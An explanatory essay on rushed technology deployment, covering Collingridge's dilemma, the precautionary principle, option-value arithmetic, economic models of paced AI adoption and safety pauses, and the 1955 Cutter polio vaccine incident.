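# Rushed deployment of powerful technologies: what the record of haste and preparation shows, and what hurries AI

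## What it means to rush a technology into use

Rushed deployment means releasing a technology into real use before its makers, or the officials who oversee them, have finished a feasible test or safeguard that could have changed the decision. Deployment includes use by the public, by customers and by the developer's own staff. An AI company whose engineers rely on a new model in their daily work has deployed it, even if no one outside the company can use it. The problem arises wherever a new product could hurt many people, as in medicine, aviation, biology, self-driving cars and AI. One common response is proportionate caution, which means scaling delay and safeguards to the probability, size and permanence of the possible harm, and to what would be lost by waiting.

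Whether a technology is rushed into use doesn't depend on how quickly it was built. A contractor who puts three crews on a bridge can finish in half the usual time and still test it with loaded lorries before it opens. Another contractor can take ten years and then rush the bridge into use by skipping the load test because the opening date has already been set.

The test also has to be feasible. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reports that most scientific reviews at the time had found mobile phones probably harmless over less than ten years of use, and that several had found too little information to judge longer use. Nobody could have collected twenty years of data on users before phones were released. The missing study is a reason to keep watching for harm, but it does not make the launch rushed. Skipping a test also does not make a deployment rushed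 if release would have been the right choice under every plausible result. Even a rushed deployment can be justified. In an epidemic, for example, the people in charge may be right to go ahead before the last result is in.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone deciding whether to release a technology can release something harmful or hold back something that would have helped. Writers on regulation call a missed danger a false negative and a rule against a non-existent danger a false positive. The US National Academies point out that these categories are a simplification, because real problems are seldom black and white and the danger of a substance is often a matter of degree.

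The victims of a harmful release are usually easier to identify than the victims of a delay. Two cases from Hansen and Tickner show why. In 1976 the US government began to vaccinate the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, among people who had had the injection. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Whatever the merits of each claim, the claimants were identifiable people who knew when they had been injected. The second case is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and pests. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food. From the early 1980s one expert committee after another judged irradiated food safe to eat. In the years between, some people presumably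 caught food poisoning that irradiation would have prevented, but nobody can say who they were, so none of them could sue. The same is true of patients who die while a useful drug waits for approval.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out in *More late lessons from early warnings* that the benefits and harms that occur take the place of others, which might have fallen on different people. A decision to wait also harms people, and those who make it do not know them.

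This asymmetry holds best when an injury is sudden, distinctive and soon after use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a more typical pattern in which an innovation's benefits are concrete and immediate, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. Its most striking example is coal. The article puts the eventual toll of the famous 1986 Chernobyl reactor fire at roughly 4,000 deaths, and the toll of respiratory illness from American coal-fired power stations at 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. By those figures, replacing the coal plants with Soviet reactors would have saved lives even if it had caused three Chernobyls a year. Yet the harm from coal is so diffuse that hardly anyone could name a person it killed.

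It is hard to predict which way officials will lean. Fear of identifiable victims should make them slow to approve new technologies. But Hansen and Tickner, drawing on work by Ozonoff and Boden, list reasons for an agency to ignore a hazard in a product already on the market: once it admits the hazard, the public expects action, the remedy may hinder economic development, and the industry may accuse the agency of stirring up hysteria.

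### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why these decisions are hard to get right. To steer a technology away from harm, people must know what harm it will do and still be able to change it. Collingridge argued that both conditions are seldom met at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a line quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

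Collingridge's illustration was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it had no way to foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. That July, the House of Lords debated the dust that cars raised (Hansard, 1908). A Royal Commission had already suggested altering the car, treating the road or regulating speed. People could see the dust, so they could look for remedies while cars were still easy to change. By the time people knew about the harm from exhaust, whole cities depended on the car.

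Several things make a technology harder to change once it is in use. Technologies come to depend on one another, so that a change to one forces changes to many. Companies and workers acquire a stake in keeping the technology as it is. Genus and Stirling add competition and scale. Collingridge thought competition could lead rivals to concentrate on perfecting one path and take less interest in alternatives. At large scale, long lead times and expensive, specialised plant make a mistake slow and costly to undo. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that freedom of choice is greatest the first time a technology appears. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies this passage to the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the pattern in generative AI, where companies moved faster than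 policy and many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. He gave up on prediction and relied instead on what he called corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to reverse. In practice, that means keeping several options open, choosing low fixed costs when in doubt, and building many small units rather than a few huge ones.

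Croy rightly objects that corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could budget for smog monitors, so the ignorance that makes flexibility attractive also makes it impossible to know how much to spend on it. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. He answers his own objection by arguing that knowledge arrives gradually. Forecasters in 1990 could predict the consequences of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car, and for most new technologies, foresight falls somewhere between complete ignorance and what we know in hindsight.

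Four decades of experience mostly support Croy's view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews how industrial countries managed environmental and safety risks over that time and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its strongest version suggests. New machines often do harm in ways regulators already understand, such as burning fuel and leaving waste. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse because their disasters are rare and complicated, but a limited number of skilled operators run them and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules, so engineers can build in many layers of protection. The dilemma is most severe when the mechanism of harm is itself new, as with the gases that thinned the ozone layer, when the harm depends on how people choose to use a product, or when the technology is so loosely defined that a rule may miss its target. The article places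 AI in this last group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

### Finding out before it is too late

How much an early mistake matters depends on irreversibility, which is how hard it is to undo a deployment or its harm. Pruning an old oak too hard is a less serious mistake than felling it, because the pruned branches can grow back. Stopping a deployment doesn't always undo its harm. A shop can take a faulty heater off its shelves in an afternoon, but that won't restore a house that one of the heaters has already burned down.

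People learn about risks in two ways. In learning by waiting, knowledge comes with time, without wider use. Someone who paints a spare board and leaves it outdoors over the winter will know by spring whether the paint peels, so delay is very useful. In learning by doing, knowledge comes only from wider use. A family finds out whether the wiring in an old house can carry the oven, the kettle and two heaters together by switching them all on. Another year of waiting teaches them nothing unless an electrician uses the time to test the wiring. Economists have used this difference to build formal models of when to act.

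Collingridge's dilemma is worst when people can learn about a technology's harms only by using it, because the wider use that reveals the harms also makes the technology hard to withdraw. The usual compromise is staged release, in which the maker deploys to a small group and widens the group as evidence comes in. However, a small group may never reveal a harm that is rare or that appears only when everybody uses the product at once. A stage also protects people only if the maker is prepared to halt the release at that stage.

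*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two other ways out of the dilemma. Governments can keep regulation flexible enough to change as understanding grows, or researchers can try to predict as early as possible what futures a technology might bring about.

### How far to trust the record

Most of what anyone knows about rushed deployment comes from case histories, which are a skewed sample. A launch that skips a test and kills people leads to an inquiry and books, while one that skips the same test and goes well leaves almost no record. Someone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that skipped tests usually end in disaster, but cannot tell whether that is true. For this reason, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who compared American and European regulation, insisted on using a representative sample of policies instead of rhetoric and impressions.

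A good outcome can also mislead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that where disasters are rare and large, few deaths do not prove that a technology was managed well, since a few decades without a disaster may be luck.

Hindsight adds a second distortion. After a crash, investigators search the files and find the memo that predicted it, but nobody searches the files of the aircraft that flew safely, which may contain a dozen warnings just as serious. Hindsight has the opposite effect on false alarms. In 1977 the US required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists later came to agree that it does not have that effect in people. The label looks silly now, but as Hansen and Tickner point out, officials in 1977 could not have known that the rat was a special case.

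Case histories are therefore better at showing how a test came to be skipped than at showing how often skipping one leads to harm.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, had this problem in its own work. In 2001 it published 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, and all of them involved missed warnings. The agency had asked its authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. It had also looked for false alarms to include, but found none it thought strong enough, even after inviting industry to send examples. The agency acknowledged the gap, and Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, published in 2013, was the attempt to fill it.

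The chapter draws on a literature search and expert interviews, which yielded 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, the saccharin label, the long resistance to food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that returned but did far less damage than expected. The full list divides as follows.

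| Category | Cases | What put a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain hazard or exposure, or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | An alarm, but no regulatory action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
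| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk can create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted, and later evidence showed no such risk | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their conclusion is open to question mainly because they wrote the definition of a false alarm and then judged each case against it. Hansen was also on the editorial team for the whole volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, according to its acknowledgements. The selection of cases is a smaller concern, because most of the 88 came from a handful of books, several by outspoken critics of regulation, who had good reason to choose their best examples.

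The definition matters because proof of safety is rare. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. Under a rule that demands such proof, a false alarm can remain among the undecided cases for decades. Without the 32 undecided cases and the 11 on which no regulator acted, the share counted as false alarms rises from one in 22 to four in 45, or about one in eleven.

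Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria label highly uncertain risks "real" where nobody has demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, they mistook deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions for true values. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, made a cruder version of this complaint on the Cambridge Network website. It wrongly claimed that the review left the safety of the MMR vaccine an open question. The chapter lists MMR as an unregulated alarm and reports that large studies found no link to autism. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

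Even if all their judgements are right, four in 88 measures only how well the critics' examples stand up to a strict test. It does not show how often regulators raise false alarms, and it cannot support the chapter's claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because nobody counted the missed dangers in the same way.

The swine flu case is also hard to class as excessive caution. President Ford defended the programme as a gamble "on the side of caution", and the cautious course was to give a new vaccine to as many as 200 million people before the next flu season.

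## How to work out a proportionate pace

President Ford could call vaccinating a whole country cautious because holding back was also risky. So officials who are told to be careful also need to know which risk to be careful about. The best-known attempt to turn caution into a rule is the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one.

### The precautionary principle

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A government can accept this and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

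The strong form requires much more. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They declared that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong form also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

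In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form of the principle forbids both action and inaction. Suppose a town considers a new disinfectant for its drinking water. The chemical might cause disease, so the strong form rules it out until someone proves it safe. But untreated water causes disease too, so the strong form also rules out leaving it untreated. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they consider only some of the consequences. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, assume that nature is benign, and fear air crashes more than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily.

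Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defended the strong form as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to do the research. This partly answers Sunstein, because a burden of proof does give regulators a direction. But someone still has to decide how much proof is enough, and a regulator who demands near certainty will run into Sunstein's problem again.

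The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) advises officials to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review their measures as the science changes. The measures must also be proportionate. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. On the burden of proof, the Commission accepted that some products need approval before sale, but refused to make this a general rule.

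However, the Commission defined a proportionate measure as one that fits "the chosen level of protection", and it regarded the choice of that level as political. A government that chooses a very high level can defend almost any ban as proportionate. The guidelines give officials a sensible list of things to weigh, but no way to work out whether a product should wait a month or ten years.

### Option value

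Economists had already worked out part of the answer in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits a year can still build, and can first take account of any news about how much the wilderness is worth. After building, the owner can no longer act on such news, because the wilderness cannot be restored.

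A calculation that treats the choice as now or never leaves out this advantage, which is called the option value of waiting. Henry showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. This is true even if the planner has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average result.

Delaying a launch has no option value if the launch is easy to reverse, if nobody will learn anything during the delay, or if the company would launch whatever the results.

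### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is either safe or dangerous. If it is safe, it yields 10 a year for two years. If it is dangerous, it yields nothing, and full release does permanent harm of 200. Its maker has three choices:

- Release it fully now.
- Wait a year, learn the truth, and release it for the second year only if it is safe.
- Release it at one-tenth scale for the first year, which also reveals the truth, and then expand only if it is safe. If it is dangerous, the small release does harm of 20.

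If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, then on average full release is worth 20(1 − p) − 200p, waiting is worth 10(1 − p), and the small release is worth 11(1 − p) − 20p.

| Chance of danger | Full release now | Wait a year and learn | One-tenth scale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 15.6 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| 5 per cent | 9 | 9.5 | 9.45 |
| 10 per cent | −2 | 9 | 7.9 |

If the maker waits, it gives up the first year's benefit, worth 10(1 − p) on average, but avoids an expected harm of 200p. These are equal when p is 10/210, or about 4.8 per cent. The maker should release fully if p is lower than that and wait if it is higher.

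Comparing full release only with never releasing gives a different answer. Full release has a positive expected value for any p below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent, so at 5 per cent someone making only this comparison would go ahead and expect to gain 9, although waiting is worth 9.5. When p is between 4.8 and 9.1 per cent, full release is better than never releasing but worse than waiting.

In practice, proportionate caution means that the threshold changes with the possible harm and benefit. If the harm is 2,000 instead of 200, the maker should wait at any chance of danger above 0.5 per cent. If the maker could undo half of the original harm, the threshold would rise to 9.1 per cent. It would also rise to 9.1 per cent if each year's benefit were 20 instead of 10, because waiting would then give up twice as much benefit.

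The small release is never the best choice in this table. When waiting reveals as much as a trial would, a trial is just full release on a smaller scale, so it is worth running only when the odds favour release.

The result changes if the maker learns nothing by waiting. Release after an idle year, for the second year alone, is then worth 10 − 210p. That is negative at both 5 and 10 per cent, so the maker would never release, and waiting is worth zero. The small release is still worth 9.45 at 5 per cent and 7.9 at 10 per cent, so it is the best choice in both cases. It remains the best choice until the chance of danger reaches about 35 per cent, when the maker should give up on the technology.

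All this assumes that a release one-tenth the size does one-tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for a faulty appliance, but not for a virus or a computer worm, which can spread as well from a small release as from a large one. If the small release risked the full harm of 200, its value at 5 per cent would fall from 9.45 to 0.45, and at 10 per cent it would be −10.1. The example also assumes that the trial shows for certain whether the product is dangerous. But a dangerous product can go a year without causing harm, and a maker who takes that as proof of safety will expand the release.

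### When time reveals the danger

Economists have recently built fuller models of the same choice, mostly with AI in mind. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes a case for starting slowly. In its model, every sector of the economy uses an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector that had switched, and some of those sectors could not switch back.

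They assume that people learn about the risk just by waiting, so each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have switched. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, the average wait is 20 years. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

A planner acting for society should switch a sector to the new technology when

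αN − O > μλη [ O/(r − g) + (δ − α)N/(r − G) ]

The left side is what the sector gains now. N is the quality of the new technology, α is how well it suits the sector, and O is what the old technology produces. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the lasting loss from being stuck with the new technology, which is the old technology's lost output plus the net damage from the new one, where δ is the damage per unit of quality. r is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

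Sectors with little to lose pass this test first, and the rest follow as the fear of disaster fades. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it typically speeds up later. If all sectors were alike, they would adopt the technology at the same time.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, after an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology and never ends in sectors that cannot switch back, so the last term in the bracket grows without limit as G approaches r. A short delay sacrifices little of the benefit, because most of it lies far in the future. In their example, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The faster technology still begins to spread earlier, after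 about 9 years rather than about 18, because it soon becomes much better than the old one.

This result depends on the damage being large and growing in proportion to the technology's productivity, as the abstract of the published *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) states. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) held the damage constant in their *Online Appendix*, faster growth led to faster adoption. They argue that proportional damage is a reasonable assumption for AI because a more capable system can do more harm in the wrong hands. That argument is persuasive for cyberattacks but less obviously right for one of their own examples, language models that make pupils learn less, since a model twice as capable need not do twice the harm. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

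Private firms in the model switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct both problems, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. A cruder remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

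### When only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed learning by waiting mostly for simplicity, but much of the case for delay depends on that assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans assumed learning by doing instead. The chance of discovering a harm in the first of his model's two periods equals the share of possible use that has gone ahead, so it ranges from zero with no release to certainty with full release.

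Suppose first that society can withdraw the technology. Each period of full use brings a benefit b, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Let μ be the chance that it is harmful, and β the weight on the second period. Full release brings b − μd in the first period. It brings a further β(1 − μ)b in the second, because society keeps the technology only if no harm has appeared. The total is positive when

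μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

The threshold formula in the January 2024 manuscript has an incorrect minus sign in its denominator, which makes the threshold too high, but correcting it does not change the conclusion. With a benefit of 10, damage of 50 and β at 0.9, a planner who cannot learn from use would release the technology only if the chance of harm were at most 20 per cent. A planner who can learn should release it at up to 32 per cent, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is worth keeping.

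If society cannot withdraw the technology, being able to learn from its use moves both cautious and confident planners towards partial release. With the same numbers and a 15 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would release the technology fully, but one who can learn should begin at about 73 per cent of full scale to limit any permanent damage. At a 22 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would not release it at all, but one who can learn should begin at about 44 per cent.

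We can describe Gans's results by comparing each case with a world where nobody learns anything. An optimist here is a planner who would release the technology even in that world.

| | Learning by doing | Learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible release | Faster | No change |
| Irreversible release | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

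The case for speed depends on learning much more from a large release than from a small one. If a trial on 1 per cent of users reveals almost everything, there is little reason to expose the other 99 per cent. Gans's best examples of what a small trial would miss involve people changing their behaviour. When AI enters schools, it may at first make homework harder to assess and discourage pupils, and only later give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test or short trial could detect the early problems but miss the later benefit.

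The model also works only if the harm appears soon after use begins. If the harm is slow to appear, as with coal smoke, faster adoption only puts more people at risk before anyone notices.

### Controlling an optimistic developer

So far the planner has made the decision, but in practice a developer usually makes it and may honestly believe that the risk is small. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a regulator who faces such a developer and can first require a trial on a limited number of users.

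In their model, a trial with n users produces useful information with probability (n/k)^a, where k is the number of users that guarantees it and a is less than 1. Each extra user therefore adds less to the chance of learning something. If a is one half, a trial four times as large only doubles that chance. When the risk is low enough, the regulator should allow full release at once. Otherwise it should order a trial, which should be larger when the information is worth more and smaller when each extra user adds more expected harm. Without regulation, the developer would run a larger trial than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm to other people and also expects less harm.

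Guerreiro and colleagues show why economists' usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm, fails here. If the developer pays after the damage is done, an optimist expects a small bill and releases anyway. If it pays in advance, the right tax depends on what the developer believes, and a developer would pretend to be worried to pay less. Limiting the number of users during a trial avoids this problem, because the regulator doesn't need to know anyone's private beliefs. After the trial, the regulator approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

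This is only as good as the regulator's judgement. The model measures welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and assumes that developers are never more worried than society. If the regulator is wrongly alarmed, it will use the same powers to keep a good product off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risk.

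Their treatment of irreversible release is less convincing. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, which makes trials pointless, so the regulator approves a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and bans it otherwise. But a small release can be irreversible for the people in it and still protect everyone else. In the worked example above, the harm from the small release was permanent, yet the trial was the best choice whenever waiting provided no information and the chance of danger was between 5 and 35 per cent.

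The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, handle this case better. In their model, the scale of a technology can only increase, but it can increase in steps, and people learn both by doing and by waiting. Their solution is a cap that the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows, and the firm is free to expand as it likes up to that cap.

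They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the firm may know or want within the limits of the model. This is because the firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. If even this firm wants to go more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a danger that the regulator has missed, and society gains from its restraint. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

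The argument fails for a firm that is more cautious than society. A company that fears lawsuits, or that earns only a small part of what its product is worth to the public, may expand too slowly, and a cap cannot make it expand faster. The theorem also does not determine the level of the cap, so the regulator still has to estimate the chance of danger, the size of the harm and the speed of learning.

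### When a longer pause lowers the risk

A pause can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when an extra month of this work would lower the total risk that advanced AI causes a permanent loss of human control. In Gan's analysis, some of this risk comes from having a powerful model in operation and builds up every month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however quickly the developer takes it. Slowing down without learning anything therefore raises the total risk, because the steps are just as dangerous and people are exposed to the existing models for longer.

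A short pause lowers the total risk when

mA > w

Here m is the proportion of later danger removed by the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending one more month with the current model. On risk alone, a month's pause is worthwhile if the future danger it removes, mA, is greater than w.

Gan illustrates this with estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. That makes A about 1.386 in the model's units. At the start, a month of safety research removes about 8.3 per cent of the later danger (m is 0.0861) and w is only 0.00235, so an extra month saves about 0.117. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent.

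The 40 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, which had estimated that outcome for a system of strict safety checks. Gan chose the value of m that would reproduce this estimate, so the figure is not a finding. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and if it removes none, every month of pause adds risk.

The timing result is more informative. As models become more powerful, pausing becomes more dangerous, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. In this scenario, an extra month of pause stops helping 15.9 months into the 18. The cut-off moves to 16.7 months if the developer switches its research computers to safety work during the pause, and to 14.8 if it uses them to serve customers. These dates don't depend on the 75 per cent figure, which is far above the 5 to 10 per cent typical in surveys of AI researchers. If every danger in the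 model were smaller in the same proportion, a pause would help in the same months but help less.

The advice to pause early depends on what researchers learn staying useful. Suppose half of it becomes obsolete as models improve, while stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 per cent to 27. The formula also assumes that after the pause the developer continues exactly as it would have done without one. In reality it would have more computing power by then and could move faster.

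Gan's condition in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) covers only risk, so meeting it doesn't show that a pause is worthwhile overall. Gan estimates the loss to customers separately and doesn't convert it into risk. The term w also excludes dangers unrelated to AI. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous. If a pause delays a technology that would have prevented a pandemic, the danger of that pandemic belongs with w on the right-hand side, and the pause has to achieve more to be worthwhile.

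## Three vaccine programmes run at speed: polio in 1955, swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in 2020

Vaccines are given mostly to healthy people, so a bad one harms some people who would never have fallen ill. During an epidemic, though, every month of testing leaves more people exposed to the disease. The United States hurried vaccines into use in 1955, 1976 and 2020, and saved time differently in each case.

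### Polio, 1955

Most people infected with the polio virus barely notice it, but in some it destroys the nerves that control the muscles. In 1952, the worst year for polio in American history, it paralysed about 21,000 people. Jonas Salk, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, made a vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and killing it with formaldehyde. The dead virus could not cause disease, but the body still made antibodies against it. According to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists, Salk used killed virus to simplify testing and get the vaccine to the public sooner.

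In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, ran a field trial of a polio vaccine with about 1.8 million schoolchildren. Roughly half a million received the vaccine. The others received a dummy injection or none, so that researchers could compare the groups.

Each batch of vaccine for the trial had to pass safety tests in the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' tests, because they still contained live virus. The organisers postponed the trial by four weeks, reviewed the vaccine and had Salk try commercially made batches on some 7,500 children.

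While Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan analysed the trial results, the Foundation ordered up to 27 million one-cubic-centimetre doses of vaccine to keep the manufacturers in production. If the trial had failed, the vaccine would have been wasted, but no child would have been hurt. From January 1955 the manufacturers sent records and samples to the government laboratory so it could begin checking them before the results were known.

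On 12 April 1955 Francis announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. The government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a study of polio vaccine publicity. By the next day the laboratory had released 13 batches, four of them from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company.

However, the trial had not tested Cutter's vaccine. To reduce variation, the Foundation had used vaccine from only the two largest manufacturers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. The licensed vaccine also left out a preservative that had weakened some trial batches, and the government regarded the new version as technically a different product. Not every batch still went through three laboratories, and for most, officials relied on the manufacturer's records. Before release, they completed their own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half the batches, and monkey tests on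 six.

### How live virus got through

Salk assumed that formaldehyde killed the virus at a steady rate. If it destroyed nine-tenths of the remaining live virus each day, a manufacturer could work out how many days would leave practically none. But the Public Health Service found that manufacturers often detected live virus after the process should have finished. The usual explanation is that clumps of virus and cell debris shielded some particles from the formaldehyde.

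Testing the finished vaccine could not make up for this. Suppose a 100-litre batch, enough for 100,000 doses, contains 100 live particles. A half-litre sample has about a 39 per cent chance of containing any of them, so a batch can pass the test and still infect people.

A manufacturer that repeatedly found live virus in its batches had good reason to doubt its process. The government never saw this pattern because it asked for records only of the batches that manufacturers wanted to sell, not the ones they had thrown away.

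Historians also describe a more direct warning from Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at the government laboratory. In 1954 she found that samples from Cutter paralysed some of her monkeys. She told her superiors, but the government still licensed the vaccine. The Public Health Service did not mention her in its published chronology of the affair.

### The harm and the repair

The first report of a paralysed child who had received Cutter vaccine came from Chicago on 25 April, and five more followed from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. By then, most of the children who would fall ill had already been vaccinated.

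Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (1956), counted 204 cases linked to Cutter. Of these, 158 involved paralysis, and 11 people died. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine, while 105 were relatives of vaccinated people and 20 had caught the disease in the wider community. Later counts vary. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

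The damage was concentrated in a few batches. About 44,000 children in Idaho and other states received one of two batches at school clinics, and 67 cases were linked to these batches, a rate of 152 per 100,000 injections. The rate for Cutter's other school batches never exceeded 15 per 100,000. Langmuir and colleagues also strongly suspected one batch from another company, Wyeth, although repeated tests never found live virus in it.

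On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination while scientists inspected the factories. Some vaccine was cleared again within a week. By 27 May all six manufacturers had accepted new rules that required more sensitive testing at two critical points, including a test on vaccine from the final containers. Government scientists also began working inside the factories. By that autumn, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any batch released under the new rules.

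The vaccine still prevented much more paralysis than it caused. In New York State outside New York City, the paralysis rate between May and October 1955 was 4.0 per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 20.9 among unvaccinated children. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the vaccine prevented about 76 cases in that area. If the same difference held for the five million or so people vaccinated that spring, it prevented roughly 850 cases nationwide, about five times as many as Cutter caused. The national estimate is rough because polio varied greatly from place to place and parents who chose vaccination may have differed from those who didn't.

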